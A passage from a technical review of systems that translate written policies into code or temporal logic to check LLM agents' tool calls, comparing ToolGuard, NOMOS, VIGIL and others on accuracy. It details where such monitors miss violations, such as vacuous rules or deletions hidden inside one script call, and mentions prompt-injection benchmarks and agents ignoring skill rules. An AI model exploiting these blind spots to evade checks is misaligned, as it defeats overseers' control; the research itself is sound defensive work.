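NOMOS checks the rules themselves against the tool descriptions and its two tables. Suppose the model had attached R2 and R3 to `get_order` as well as to `cancel_order`. The compiler would remove R2 from `get_order` because confirmations apply only to tools that change something. It would also remove R3 from there, because the agent calls `get_order` to find out whether an order is pending, and a rule may not block the tool used to satisfy it. The compiler discards rules that nothing in the domain can satisfy and flags rules that require contradictory statuses for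 the same tool. But it tests for deadlocks one rule at a time, so it accepts two rules that each block the tool the other needs.

Yu, Kim and Choi counted how often these checks found a fault. Over five attempts, the open-weight model gemma-4-26B produced 79 candidate rules for the airline policy, and 29 of them (37%) had a structural fault. For retail, 7 of 53 (13%) did. Merging duplicates across the five attempts accounted for most of the reduction to the final 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. A frontier model also made such mistakes. Six of its 91 candidates read an argument that the tool doesn't take, and one finished rule would have blocked all 14 airline tools until the customer authenticated, even though the airline domain has no authentication tool.

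Vacuous rules are harder to notice because they never cause an error. If the model wrote R3 as "block the call if the status is 'Delivered'", with a capital letter that the database never uses, every run would pass. Comparing the rule with the permitted values in the tool description would reveal the mistake.

### Step 7: return the errors to the model and repeat

The model receives the error messages and rewrites the function. ToolGuard also feeds test results into this loop, and a model writes the tests too. In the final passes of step 1, the model that reads the policy also describes situations that would keep or break each rule. A model then turns these descriptions into small test programs and makes up the tool replies they need. For R3, one description might be of a customer asking to cancel a delivered order. The test makes `get_order` return "delivered" and passes if the guard blocks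 the call. The loop ends when all tests pass or the attempts run out.

The first version of `require_confirmation` might accept any "yes" in the conversation, even one about a different order. A test in which the customer confirms W1 and the agent cancels W2, as in trajectory C, would expose the fault, and the model would add the order number to the check. If the model doesn't write such a test, the loop ends without fixing the fault. A model that treats the customer's opening request as a confirmation will probably write tests that do the same. Passing the tests therefore shows that the code matches the model's interpretation of the policy, which may be wrong.

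*TellOnce* reduces this risk somewhat by using a separate model call to label the examples without access to the expected labels. If a check still fails after three rounds of revision, the rule becomes guidance or stays inactive. The system in *interwhen* (2026) generates a proof that the code matches a formal specification, though a person must still compare the specification with the policy.

### Step 8: test on example runs and freeze the version

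The shop's four trajectories can serve as a small test set because the finished checker should pass A and D and fail B and C. Recordings of an agent working without a guard provide many more runs. NOMOS replays its rules over such recordings and counts how often each rule would have blocked a call in a run that the benchmark scored as a success.

Replaying successful runs exposed a rule that was structurally sound but almost the opposite of the policy. The telecom policy tells agents to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The rule blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in the replay. NOMOS flags a rule only if it blocks at least 90% of the calls to a tool in those runs, so this check misses rules that are too lax.

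After the tests, the shop saves the code and stops calling the translator. Langflow is a program for building agents, and its manual *Policies (Beta)* describes a ToolGuard component with one mode that generates guards and another that only applies saved ones. QuadSentinel is also designed to check at startup that nobody has altered the compiled policy.

### ToolGuard's results on the airline tasks

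One of the IBM researchers wrote 61 tests by hand to score the finished guards, and another reviewed the tests. They are separate from the model-written tests in the loop and cover the six airline tools that change data. GPT-4.1's guards passed 82% of them on average when the model worked from the hand-made mapping, and 75% when it worked from GPT-4o's mapping. With the hand-made mapping, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's guards passed 80% and GPT-4o's only 31%. Failures were more common on tests where the guard should have allowed the call, which Zwerdling and colleagues attribute to hallucinated code that kept the guard from running to the end.

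The live trial covered the 22 airline tasks, out of 50, in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Without guards, the agent succeeded in 45% of its attempts and solved 5 of the 22 tasks in all ten attempts. With automatically generated guards, it succeeded in 68.5% of attempts and solved 11 tasks every time. Showing the agent the policy again before each action, without guards, raised the number of tasks it solved every time only from 5 to 6, so the guards did more than remind the agent of the rules.

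The choice of tasks favours ToolGuard, though, because a guard that blocks too much does little harm when the customer's request should be refused. The hand-written tests suggest that these guards did block too much. The other 28 tasks would have been a better test of how often the guards block permitted requests. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models, and current ones would probably write fewer broken functions.

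### Design choices

**How often to translate.** ToolGuard, NOMOS and QuadSentinel translate a policy once. The in-car assistant in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) translates its policy again at the first turn of every conversation, so policy changes take effect at once and a bad translation affects only one conversation. This seems poorly suited to grading agents, because two identical runs could get different verdicts and nobody can review each translation in advance. GuardAgent, an earlier system, writes new code for every check, which is also slow. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GuardAgent added 124% to the agent's running time, while QuadSentinel added 33%.

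Systems differ in how much freedom they give the model. ToolGuard's model writes free-form Python. The in-car system has the model fill in a form with five slots: a tool to read, a pattern for field names, a comparison, a threshold, and the action that must follow. For example, one rule requires the car to close every window more than 20% open when the air conditioning comes on. In the form, this becomes an instruction to read the window positions and close each window whose value is above 20.

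NOMOS is about as strict. The model may only complete the phrase "block when" with a condition from a fixed list, and ordinary code works out whether the result is a prohibition or a precondition. When the model could phrase rules freely, it reversed some of them, so that they blocked the permitted case. Yu, Kim and Choi report that these reversals disappeared with the fixed list, although a badly chosen condition can have the same effect, as the payment-request rule shows. A fixed list can also reduce coverage, because the model cannot express a rule if nobody has written the condition that rule needs.

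In the ToolGuard paper, human review is optional, and the review screen shows which parts of the policy no rule covers yet. Review is an expected step in the current package. According to its PyPI page, the developers deliberately left the rule-extraction and code-writing stages unconnected so that someone can correct the rules and examples in between. In the tests, replacing GPT-4o's mapping with the hand-made one raised the pass rate from 75% to 82%, which gives a rough idea of how much review can help.

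QuadSentinel likewise lets experts correct the compiled rules before deployment. Yang and colleagues warn that the system depends on the quality of this translation. Their experiments don't show how many rules GPT-4o got wrong, because they measure only the guard as a whole. The expert review covers only the rules. During a run, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether a condition such as `sensitive_info` is true.

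### Translation without a language model

If the procedure is already in a precise form, the later steps need no language model. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) starts from SOPBench, a benchmark that stores each procedure as a tree of conditions joined by operators such as "and", "or" and "in this order". The shop's rule would be a small tree with the lookup first, then "pending" and "confirmed" joined by "and". The paper's compiler turns 830 such trees into programs in about a tenth of a second. The paper proves that a program allows the final action exactly when the tree's conditions hold, as long as the agent follows the program and reports the result of each check correctly.

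The compiler also handles dependencies between tools. If `get_order` works only after a login, the compiler places the login before `get_order`, and anything the login requires before the login. NOMOS's model turned a dependency of this kind into a deadlock.

These programs instruct an agent rather than grade one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 70.4% of 125 banking tasks with the benchmark's prose, 86.4% with the compiled text, and 92.8% when the software showed it one part of the program at a time. Weaker models did worse with the last method. Yu, Yin and colleagues did not test natural-language input, so their proof only covers what happens after someone has built the tree. For a written policy, steps 1 to 4 build the tree, and a translator can misread the policy during these steps without any later check detecting the error.

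ToolGuard's results aren't clear evidence to the contrary, because the scores don't separate errors in interpreting the rules from errors in programming them. GPT-4.1's guards failed 18% of the tests even with a hand-made mapping, but the mapping still describes each rule in prose, so GPT-4.1 had to do both.

### Resolving ambiguities first

SYNTACT, an Amazon system that turns staff procedures into executable workflows, tries to settle the meaning before it writes any code. Giroh, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Structuring the Unstructured*, built it from three modules that use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku:

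- The Clarifier generates questions about whatever the procedure leaves open. It looks for answers in internal documents, and where it finds none it makes an assumption or asks a person.
- The Planner matches the tasks to tools, drafts a Python version, and rewrites it in a small fixed grammar with lines such as IF, FOR and RETURN.
- The Implementor parses those lines with ordinary code and has a model fill in the details, such as the arguments of each call.

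In one example, a vague procedure for classifying films sends a case to a human if its ratings are "high", and the Clarifier asks what rating counts as high. For the shop, it might ask whether the customer's opening request counts as confirmation. If it instead assumes that the request is enough, it has made a decision about the policy, and the checker will enforce a rule that the shop may not want, even if every later step works correctly. The reviewer should therefore see the questions and answers along with the code.

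The full system passed 88% of its test cases, while Claude Sonnet models that did the translation in three calls passed 16 to 21%. Accuracy fell to 80% without the Clarifier, 77% without the Planner and 48% without the Implementor. The large drop when a model alone handled the last and most mechanical stage supports using ordinary code there. The Clarifier helped more when the procedure was poor. With a quarter of the steps damaged, accuracy was 76% with it and 62% without it. The end-to-end tests behind these figures used only four workflows, which the researchers had checked and corrected by hand. Performance declined on procedures of more than 100 lines.

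Making a policy more precise in prose can provide some of the benefit of translating it into code. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, kept procedures in prose but marked the requirements with keywords such as MUST and SHOULD. The keywords alone made almost no difference. When the rewritten text also named the exact tool for each step, the thresholds and the edge cases, DeepSeek V3.2's success rate on 12 kinds of business procedure rose from 61% to 83%, or to 78% counting only runs that called at least half of the expected tools. A translator has to supply the same details before it can write a formula or a function, and an organization could add them to its policy before translating it.

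## How accurately do models translate single requirements into temporal logic?

Models released in 2026 write the right temporal formula about nine times out of ten when given a short, clear requirement and a list of symbols to use. They do much worse when the formula is large or when they have to work out which symbol a phrase refers to. Published scores range from under 10% to 100%, partly because researchers count different things as correct. Hardly any of this research uses operating policies. Most of it uses robot commands and engineering requirements, though many of these have the same form as the shop's rule, such as requiring one event to come before another.

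### What counts as correct

Well-formed output, meaning formulas that a parser accepts, is the easiest thing to count. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports rates above 90% across several studies, but a high rate is little evidence that the formulas have the right meaning. For example, G( confirmed → F cancel ) is well formed, but it would require the shop's agent to cancel after every confirmation and would allow it to cancel without one.

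A stricter method compares the model's text with a reference formula. This marks some correct answers as wrong, because the same rule can take many forms. These two formulas differ in text but not in meaning:

> G( cancel → O confirmed )
>
> ¬F( cancel ∧ ¬O confirmed )

Two temporal logic formulas can have different structures and still be equivalent. For example, one might state that every cancellation has a confirmation before it, and the other that no cancellation happens without an earlier confirmation. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate each requirement five times. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate, with 83% of its translations correct, but only 37% of the pairs of its translations of the same requirement had the same structure. Several of the formulas that differed in structure were equivalent.

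Most recent studies therefore test semantic equivalence, meaning whether the model's formula and the reference formula are true of exactly the same runs. Spot, a library for temporal logic, can decide this exactly by comparing the formulas' state machines, but only if both formulas use the same symbols. If the reference contains `pending` and the model writes `status_pending`, Spot treats them as unrelated facts. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by having a language model judge every answer that doesn't match the reference exactly, though that judge can make mistakes.

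Sample trajectories with known verdicts offer a test that needs no reference formula. The danger is that a wrong formula may get every sample right. The shop's trajectories A to D, for example, can't tell these two formulas apart:

> G ∀*o* ( cancel(*o*) → ( O pending(*o*) ∧ O confirmed(*o*) ) )
>
> G ∀*o* ( cancel(*o*) → O confirmed(*o*) )

Both pass A and D and fail B and C, so a translator that omitted the words "only pending orders" would get a perfect score. To catch the mistake, the shop needs a fifth trajectory in which the customer confirms the cancellation of an order that has already shipped and the agent cancels it.

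### When the reference is only one possible reading

Testing whether a translation is equivalent to a reference formula is fair only if the requirement has one meaning. "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" could apply when both a and b are false or when at least one is. This sentence comes from a set of 36 difficult requirements that accompany an earlier tool, nl2spec. In *LTLGuard*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) translated the set with Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024. It scored 50% when they accepted only the expert's reading and 64% when they accepted any plausible one. One of the 36 is not comprehensible English ("if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover").

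The score under the expert's reading rose to 75% when the model was also given worked examples that shared sentence patterns with some of the test items. When the researchers changed the formula in such an example, the model's translation changed to match. A company could use this by writing down a few of its own conventions as worked examples.

Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSTAR*, found the same problem with current models. They audited four common benchmarks and found trivial formulas, wrong reference formulas, and a test set in which 76 of 100 items appeared in the training data. Two of the benchmarks contained many sentences like "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 stand for places. The reference formulas for these sentences allow the robot to visit AP2 before AP1, as long as it later visits both in the right order. On that reading,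 trajectory B would satisfy "first look up the order, then cancel it", which is surely not what a shop would mean.

Saha and colleagues removed the 60 items (31% of the two sets) where the strict and loose readings differ, and reworded seven sentences with an unclear "there". They prompted Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 with five examples and no other help. The models' average accuracy rose from 86% to 93% on one set and from 77% to 97% on the other. Some of the removed sentences may have been harder for other reasons, but the size of the increase suggests that many apparent errors were disagreements about what the English meant.

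The researchers' own system, NeuroSTAR, reached 96% and 100% on the cleaned sets. It collects several candidate formulas from language models, finds runs on which the formulas give different results, and has a language model judge which of those runs the sentence allows. The models that wrote the formulas then revise them.

### Larger formulas

The robot commands in one of these benchmarks average nine words. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested whether accuracy holds up for more complex requirements. They generated random formulas with up to ten propositions and up to nine levels of nested temporal operators. Fixed templates turned each formula into stiff English, and three language models paraphrased the result. This produced 5,900 sentence-formula pairs from 897 distinct formulas.

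With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 69% of the requirements correctly, GPT-5.5 67%, GPT-5.4 59%, Mistral Medium 54% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 47%. Leaving out the examples lowered each model's accuracy by no more than four percentage points.

Bayat and colleagues then used logistic regression to estimate how each kind of complexity affects the odds of a correct translation with the others held fixed. The size of the equivalent Büchi automaton, a state machine for endless runs, mattered most. A one-standard-deviation increase in its size was associated with a 56% drop in the odds. The corresponding drops were 35% for the length of the shortest equivalent formula in the benchmark, 23% for the depth of nested temporal operators, and 9% for sentence length. The effect of sentence length was statistically significant for only one of the five models.

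This is fairly good news for translating operating policies, which contain many long sentences with simple logic. The shop's rule needs only five states per order and has two levels of temporal operators, a "once" inside an "always". Random formulas combine operators in ways that nobody would write in a staff manual, so 69% probably understates how well Claude Opus 4.7 would do on typical policy rules. This wouldn't apply to rules with several exceptions and deadlines.

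Some errors came from the paraphrases. Bayat and colleagues reviewed those for which no model had produced the right formula and rewrote the faulty or unclear ones, which made up 29% of all paraphrases. This raised the average success rate by 9 to 11 points. They didn't review paraphrases that at least one model had "solved", so the corrections could only raise the scores. Even so, 29% is a large share, given that the models that wrote the paraphrases were told to keep the exact meaning.

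### Tying the symbols to a setting

A formula about `prop_1` and `prop_2` can't check anything until someone decides which event each symbol stands for, a step researchers call grounding. The shop's translator did this when it replaced "look up" with a tool call and "pending" with a field.

English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, built the VLTL-Bench benchmark to measure grounding separately. It has 43 sentence templates, 36 of them from nl2spec, and fills them with actions and objects from a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a traffic-light system. The wording often differs from the system's own names, so the translator must work out, for example, that "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" means `search(wine_glass)` and that a "long chair" is a `bench`. Each item includes the correct answer for every stage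 of the translation and two short runs, one that satisfies the formula and one that violates it.

The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest. When the sentences already contained placeholders, GPT-4.1-mini wrote an equivalent formula for 88 to 92% of them, and a small fine-tuned model did so for 100%. Grounding, which means matching phrases to the right symbols, was much harder. On the warehouse sentences, GPT-4.1-mini matched only 24% of phrases correctly after seeing nine examples, and 34% when the prompt included the full list of symbols. The best complete pipeline correctly translated 54% of the search-and-rescue sentences, 60% of the traffic sentences and 46% of the warehouse sentences.

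The warehouse figures are hard to reconcile because the best grounding method got every symbol right in only 13% of sentences. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but the pipeline scored far below the 100% for logic alone in all three settings.

VLTL-Bench also shows why sample runs should include violations. In search and rescue, the best pipeline's formulas accepted the satisfying run 75% of the time and rejected the violating run 79% of the time, but only 54% did both. That share matches the equivalence score, so two runs per formula were enough to catch nearly every error here. This may be because most errors were wrong symbols, which are easy to expose. Catching subtler mistakes, like the missing "pending" condition in the shop's rule, would require better-chosen runs.

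*GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, replaced the prompted model with a small classifier trained to choose from the system's list of symbols. Complete accuracy rose to between 93% and 98%. But when the researchers left one setting out of the training data, the classifier's F1 score for that setting's objects and places fell to between 61% and 73%. A company with its own tools and no training data is in a similar position.

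Grounding is still difficult for current models. When Bayat and colleagues turned their abstract formulas into instructions for a robot moving among coloured regions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell to 48%. Some of that drop may come from the wording of the instructions, which another model had paraphrased. They also tested their five models on 42 of the VLTL-Bench templates with the placeholders left in. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76% and GPT-5.5 scored 74%, both well below the older fine-tuned model's 100%. The older model may have done better because it had learned the conventions of the reference formulas in training. Most of these templates come from nl2spec, and Andresel and colleagues found some of its sentences ambiguous.

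### Requirements from real documents

Newcomb and Ochoa had six models, mostly from 2025, translate 15 requirements from seven published software specifications into temporal logic. Each model had to choose its own propositions. They scored all 450 formulas by hand, and the share of correct attempts ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2.

Accuracy varied widely between requirements. On eight of the 15, the models were right in at least 87% of attempts. But they were right only 17% of the time on a requirement to allow a manual override except under two conditions, mostly because they reversed an if-then statement. They were right 27% of the time on a requirement that only the person who started a call may talk while the others listen, because they often covered only the speaker or only the listeners.

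For 12 of the 15 requirements, all six models produced at least one correct formula in five attempts. But only two models ever got the override right, and only three got the call right. The models' failures were also hard to predict. The researchers had rated the override as medium difficulty, yet every attempt was correct for a rule they had rated as hard, which was about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happens.

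The text closest to a company policy is the Virginia driving code, which Saha and colleagues used as a realistic test. Its sections average 273 words and refer to one another. With plain prompting, two models, each run at two randomness settings, produced four candidate formulas for each text. All four had the same meaning for 87% of short robot commands but only 25% of the 108 driving code sections. For each of the other sections, either at least one formula is wrong or the section allows several readings.

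NeuroSTAR's revision process settled on a formula for 107 sections, one of them trivial. No reference formulas exist for this text, so for each of the other 106 sections, the researchers took one short run that the formula rejects and judged whether it also breaks the law. The run broke the law in 89 cases (84%).

This test is much weaker than a test of equivalence because it uses one run per formula and never checks for missed violations. For example, the section on aggressive driving lists several offences, such as speeding and following too closely, but the generated formula only says that the car must never be in the state `ego_aggressive_driving`. A run that contains this state breaks the law, so the formula would pass the test without specifying what a checker should look for.

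In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) report the lowest scores. Their corpus pairs about 219,000 requirements, from 13 fields including aerospace, medical devices and finance, with definitions of their symbols. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on most of the corpus, rewarding it for formulas that passed mechanical checks. On the test items, 93.7% of the formulas were well formed, and about 86% also passed checks that they were neither contradictory nor always true. Only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference, so about two thirds of the formulas that passed every mechanical check were not.

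The general-purpose models in this comparison are all from 2024. With five examples, GPT-4o scored 14.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15.4%. They often failed because they used symbols that the definitions didn't contain. These results are out of date, as is GPT-4o's score of 49 out of 112 aerospace requirements in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025). Even the trained model's 27.8% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a human expert would arrive at the reference formula.

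### Why the scores differ so much

| Study | What the models translated | Where the symbols came from | Scoring | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues, 2026 models | Short commands and patterns | Supplied list | Equivalence | 77–90%; 93–97% on the two cleaned sets |
| Bayat and colleagues, 2026 models | Paraphrases of random formulas | Already in the sentence | Equivalence | 47–69% |
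| Bayat and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 | Robot instructions | Model had to identify them | Equivalence | 48% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa, mostly 2025 models | Real software requirements | Model invented them | By hand | 63–83% |
| English and colleagues, models up to 2025 | Filled-in templates | Model had to identify them | Equivalence | 46–60% for the best pipeline |
| Quansah and Bonnah, 2024 models | Requirements from 13 fields | Supplied definitions | Equivalence | 13–15% with five examples |

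Any two of these studies differ in more than one respect, so comparisons within each study are more informative. In Bayat and colleagues' benchmark, scores differed by 22 points depending on the model. In Andresel and colleagues' test, changing which readings were accepted shifted the score for the same formulas by 14 points. Quansah and Bonnah's system fell from 27.8% to 19.3% without the definitions of its symbols. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 20 points lower on a harder task that required it to connect the logic to a robot's surroundings.

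Newcomb and Ochoa scored the formulas by hand, which probably raised the models' scores. They accepted any formula that captured the requirement, whatever symbols it used, and an equivalence test would have rejected many of those. Running 2026 models on Quansah and Bonnah's corpus would show how much of its difficulty was due to old models.

An organization translating its own rules can most easily reproduce the conditions in the first row, because it can supply a list of tools and fields and clarify ambiguous sentences beforehand. Accuracy above 90% on simple rules seems realistic under those conditions, but no study here has measured it on operating policies.

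### From one rule to forty

A policy contains many rules, so even a small error rate per rule can make at least one mistake likely. If a translator gets each rule right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* rules right with probability *pⁿ*. With 40 rules and 95% accuracy on each, that probability is 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13.

| Accuracy per rule | Chance that all 40 rules are right | Expected number of wrong rules |
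|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.001% | 10 |
| 90% | 1.5% | 4 |
| 95% | 13% | 2 |
| 99% | 67% | 0.4 |
| 99.7% | 89% | 0.12 |

Errors on different rules probably aren't independent, though, and without independence, 95% accuracy per rule doesn't determine how often the translator gets the whole policy right. Suppose all 40 rules depend on one definition, which the translator misreads 5% of the time, and it makes no other mistakes. It then gets every rule right 95% of the time and every rule wrong the other 5%. If it instead always gets the same two rules wrong and the other 38 right, its accuracy per rule is still 95%, but it never gets the whole policy right.

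Newcomb and Ochoa's results look more like the second case, because different models' errors were concentrated in the same few requirements. Translating the policy again, even with another company's model, may therefore repeat the mistake. However, a person who knows which kinds of rule cause trouble can focus on reviewing those.

A wrong rule leads to a wrong verdict only in runs where it gives a different answer from the correct rule and no other violation has already decided the verdict. The shop's formula without "pending" gives the wrong answer only for runs in which the agent gets a confirmation and then cancels an order that no record had shown as pending. By contrast, a rule that requires a confirmation in every run fails every run like D.

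The share of correct verdicts can be high even when a checker is missing an important rule. In 30 of Huang's 456 telecom runs, the agent restored a line whose contract had ended. A checker that lacked the rule against this but was otherwise perfect would still give the right verdict on at least 93% of the runs, but it would miss every such restoration that broke no other rule.

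## How accurate are checkers built from whole policies?

In the most direct test so far, a system called VIGIL caught 96% of the agent runs that broke a written policy and wrongly flagged 10% of those that followed it. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the system's verdicts with human labels for 152 runs. Other studies of whole policies mostly measure things that are easier to collect, such as how many rules have a checker or how often the rules block something, which are only indirect evidence of whether the verdicts are correct.

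### What the studies measure

| Measure | What it shows | How a bad checker can still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels on runs | How often the verdict is right | The labelled runs are easier than real ones |
| Coverage | How many rules have some code behind them | The code demands the wrong thing |
| Block rate | How often the rules fire | They block permitted actions |
| Agent's task success under the rules | Whether the agent still finishes its work | The agent rarely does anything the rules would affect |
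| Agreement with another checker or a model judge | Whether two readings of the policy match | Both readings contain the same mistake |

Coverage can reach 100% before anyone has checked whether the verdicts are correct. For *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of whether coding agents follow software projects' contribution rules, Claude Opus 5 wrote a checker for each of the 823 mandatory rules. The benchmark deliberately has no checkers for another 166 rules that only say what contributors "should" do, so coverage is 100% of the mandatory rules or 83% of all the rules in scope. Each checker first looks for the situation its rule applies to, and reports "inapplicable" rather than a pass if it finds none. This keeps empty passes like trajectory D's out of the compliance score. But a checker that looks for too narrow a situation will miss violations without lowering the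 coverage figure.

The denominator matters even more when code cannot enforce many of the rules. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed the policies of three agents and judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements in scope (74%). The share was 17 of 18 for an in-car assistant but only 34 of 57 for a medical-records assistant, whose policy has 88 rules in all. A checker that handled those 34 rules would cover 39% of all the rules in the medical policy, 60% of those in scope, and 100% of those judged enforceable by code.

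An agent's task success reflects the agent as much as the rules. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compiled the τ²-bench airline policy into a guard. The guard raised the success rate of a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters from 39% to 54%, but did not change the success rate of a smaller Qwen model, which rarely attempted the forbidden changes. A guard can also reduce violations without raising task success. On retail tasks, the NOMOS guard of Yu and colleagues cut the share of database changes that broke the policy from 31% to 7%, while task success stayed about the same (52% without the guard, 50% with it).

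Those violation rates come from a second set of rules, which the researchers wrote by hand and replayed over the recordings to avoid using the compiled rules to grade their own results. This is a much better test than task success, but both sets can contain the same mistake. In the airline runs without a guard, the compiled rules would have refused 228 calls, and the handwritten rules refused all 228 as well. But both sets forbid a passenger with a basic economy ticket from paying for a better cabin on the same flights, which the policy allows. A review of 43 refusals found at least four mistaken refusals of this kind.

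The result also depends on how the researchers read the policy. If every change needs its own confirmation, 66% of the unguarded agent's changes to airline bookings were violations. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together, 37% were.

Palumbo and colleagues compare FORGE's rules with a language-model judge that reads the policy and the conversation. They acknowledge that this comparison measures whether the rules match the model's interpretation, not whether they are correct against an independent human specification.

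### VIGIL's test on labelled runs

VIGIL checks agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools for a particular kind of work. A skill's documentation often contains rules, for example that the agent must validate an archive before deleting the original files. VIGIL checks them in three stages:

1. Ordinary code turns each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a success or error status, and an excerpt of the output. It also lists the vocabulary of the run, meaning every action, argument name and value that occurred.
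2. Claude Opus 4.6 receives the skill's rules and this vocabulary, and writes the rules in a small formal language. Code rejects any statement that doesn't fit the vocabulary.
3. The SMT solver Z3 tests each statement against the events. If the two are inconsistent, the run broke the rule, and the solver identifies the event responsible.

The language has six ready-made forms. They can forbid an event, allow it only after another, require a later response, require that response within a set number of events, require that a problem be resolved by the end of the run, or forbid something until another event has occurred. A more general form handles rules that fit none of these. The lookup half of the shop's rule would use the "only after" form:

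> prec( `cancel_order` with order_id = *x*, `get_order` with order_id = *x* and "pending" in the output )

The shared *x* serves the same purpose as the variable *o* in the shop's temporal formula. VIGIL's events, like Sapien's, are only tool calls, so VIGIL can't express the confirmation half of the rule.

Taking the vocabulary from the run makes grounding much easier, since the model is given the exact names it has to match. But the model then has to produce a new translation for every run, which suits grading as poorly as the in-car assistant's method of producing one for every conversation. Li and colleagues suggest storing one translation per skill instead. A check takes 4.4 seconds on average, and the model's translation accounts for over 90% of that.

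Steps that the agent skipped are also a risk, because they may be missing from the vocabulary. VIGIL's language handles this by treating a condition on a missing term as false, so a run with a cancellation and no lookup breaks the rule. But the prompt also tells the model to mark any rule it can't ground as unsupported. If the model did this because the lookup was missing, it would discard the rule in exactly the runs that break it. The results suggest that this was rare.

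| System | Violations caught (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 (95.8%) | 8 (10%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge | 48 (66.7%) | 5 (6.3%) |
| Progent | 40 (55.6%) | 47 (58.8%) |
| AgentSpec | 34 (47.2%) | 12 (15%) |
| VIGIL without argument values | 46 (63.9%) | 13 (16.2%) |
| VIGIL without the structured intermediate form | 65 (90.3%) | 10 (12.5%) |

The judge, the same model that writes VIGIL's rules, read the skill's rules and the whole run. It raised slightly fewer false alarms but missed 24 violations. Progent and AgentSpec are guards that decide on one pending call at a time, so rules about earlier events had to be approximated for them.

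The last two rows are ablations, in which the researchers removed one part of VIGIL and reran the test. Without argument values, a rule can refer to a deletion but not to which file the agent deleted, and VIGIL does no better than the judge. Removing the structured intermediate form has a smaller effect, but the model then more often wrote an unconditional ban on a single kind of event where the policy described an order of events.

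VIGIL's advantage over the judge depends on the kind of violation. Li and colleagues also used runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the text an agent reads. A single call usually reveals the violation in these runs, and VIGIL and the judge performed almost equally. VIGIL caught 298 of 300 violations with 35 false alarms, and the judge caught 297 with 34. On SafeAgentBench, which tests the plans of household robots, VIGIL caught 234 of 248 violations with 4 false alarms, and the judge caught 222 with 41.

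The 152 runs in the main test are probably easier than a random sample of real ones. A language model searched more than 4,000 published runs for likely violations, and the researchers then inspected the candidates by hand. They also added runs they had recorded with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They discarded runs with ambiguous rules or insufficient evidence, and they kept a violation only if they could point to both the rule and the events that broke it. A run could count as compliant because no checkable rule applied to it. This is a reasonable way to get reliable labels, but it leaves out the ambiguous cases that are common in real policies. The paper doesn't report how often different labellers agreed.

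The sample is also small. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 88% to 99% for violations caught, and 5% to 19% for false alarms.

VIGIL's misses came from events it couldn't observe. In one run, a script wrote an archive and deleted the original file within a single call, without the integrity check that the skill requires between those steps. The false alarms came from faulty translations, such as one that dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk calendar changes.

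Li and colleagues then tested VIGIL on 216 agent runs that used published skills from companies such as NVIDIA, Databricks and Anthropic. They replaced outside programs with stand-ins that only logged the calls. VIGIL flagged 44 runs, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them (77%) as violations. In one, a Databricks skill told the agent to stop if the command-line tool was missing or out of date, but the agent continued after its version check failed.

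Not all 34 findings are evidence of accurate translation, because some of the broken rules weren't in the skills. For example, one rule about memory limits when testing software for crashes came from a warning in the documentation of the LLVM compiler project. The skills contained the relevant facts but not the combined requirement. The researchers also didn't report how many violations there were among the 172 runs that VIGIL didn't flag.

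### How many alarms would be real?

Nearly half of the runs in VIGIL's labelled test were violations. A company whose agent mostly follows the rules will see a much larger share of false alarms, even if the checker is exactly as good as it was in the test. Let *s* be the share of violations that the checker catches, *f* the share of compliant runs on which it raises a false alarm, and *v* the share of all runs that violate the policy. Then:

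> share of alarms that are real = *s v* / ( *s v* + *f* (1 − *v*) )

Suppose 5% of runs violate the policy. With VIGIL's rates, 10,000 runs would produce:

| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violate the policy | 500 | 479 |
| Keep the policy | 9,500 | 950 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,429 |

Of the 1,429 alarms, 479 are real, about one in three. In the labelled test, nine in ten alarms were real, only because violations were so much more common there.

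The share of flagged runs is therefore a poor estimate of how often the agent breaks the rules. If *q* is the share of runs that the checker flags, then *q* = *s v* + *f* (1 − *v*), which rearranges to:

> *v* = ( *q* − *f* ) / ( *s* − *f* )

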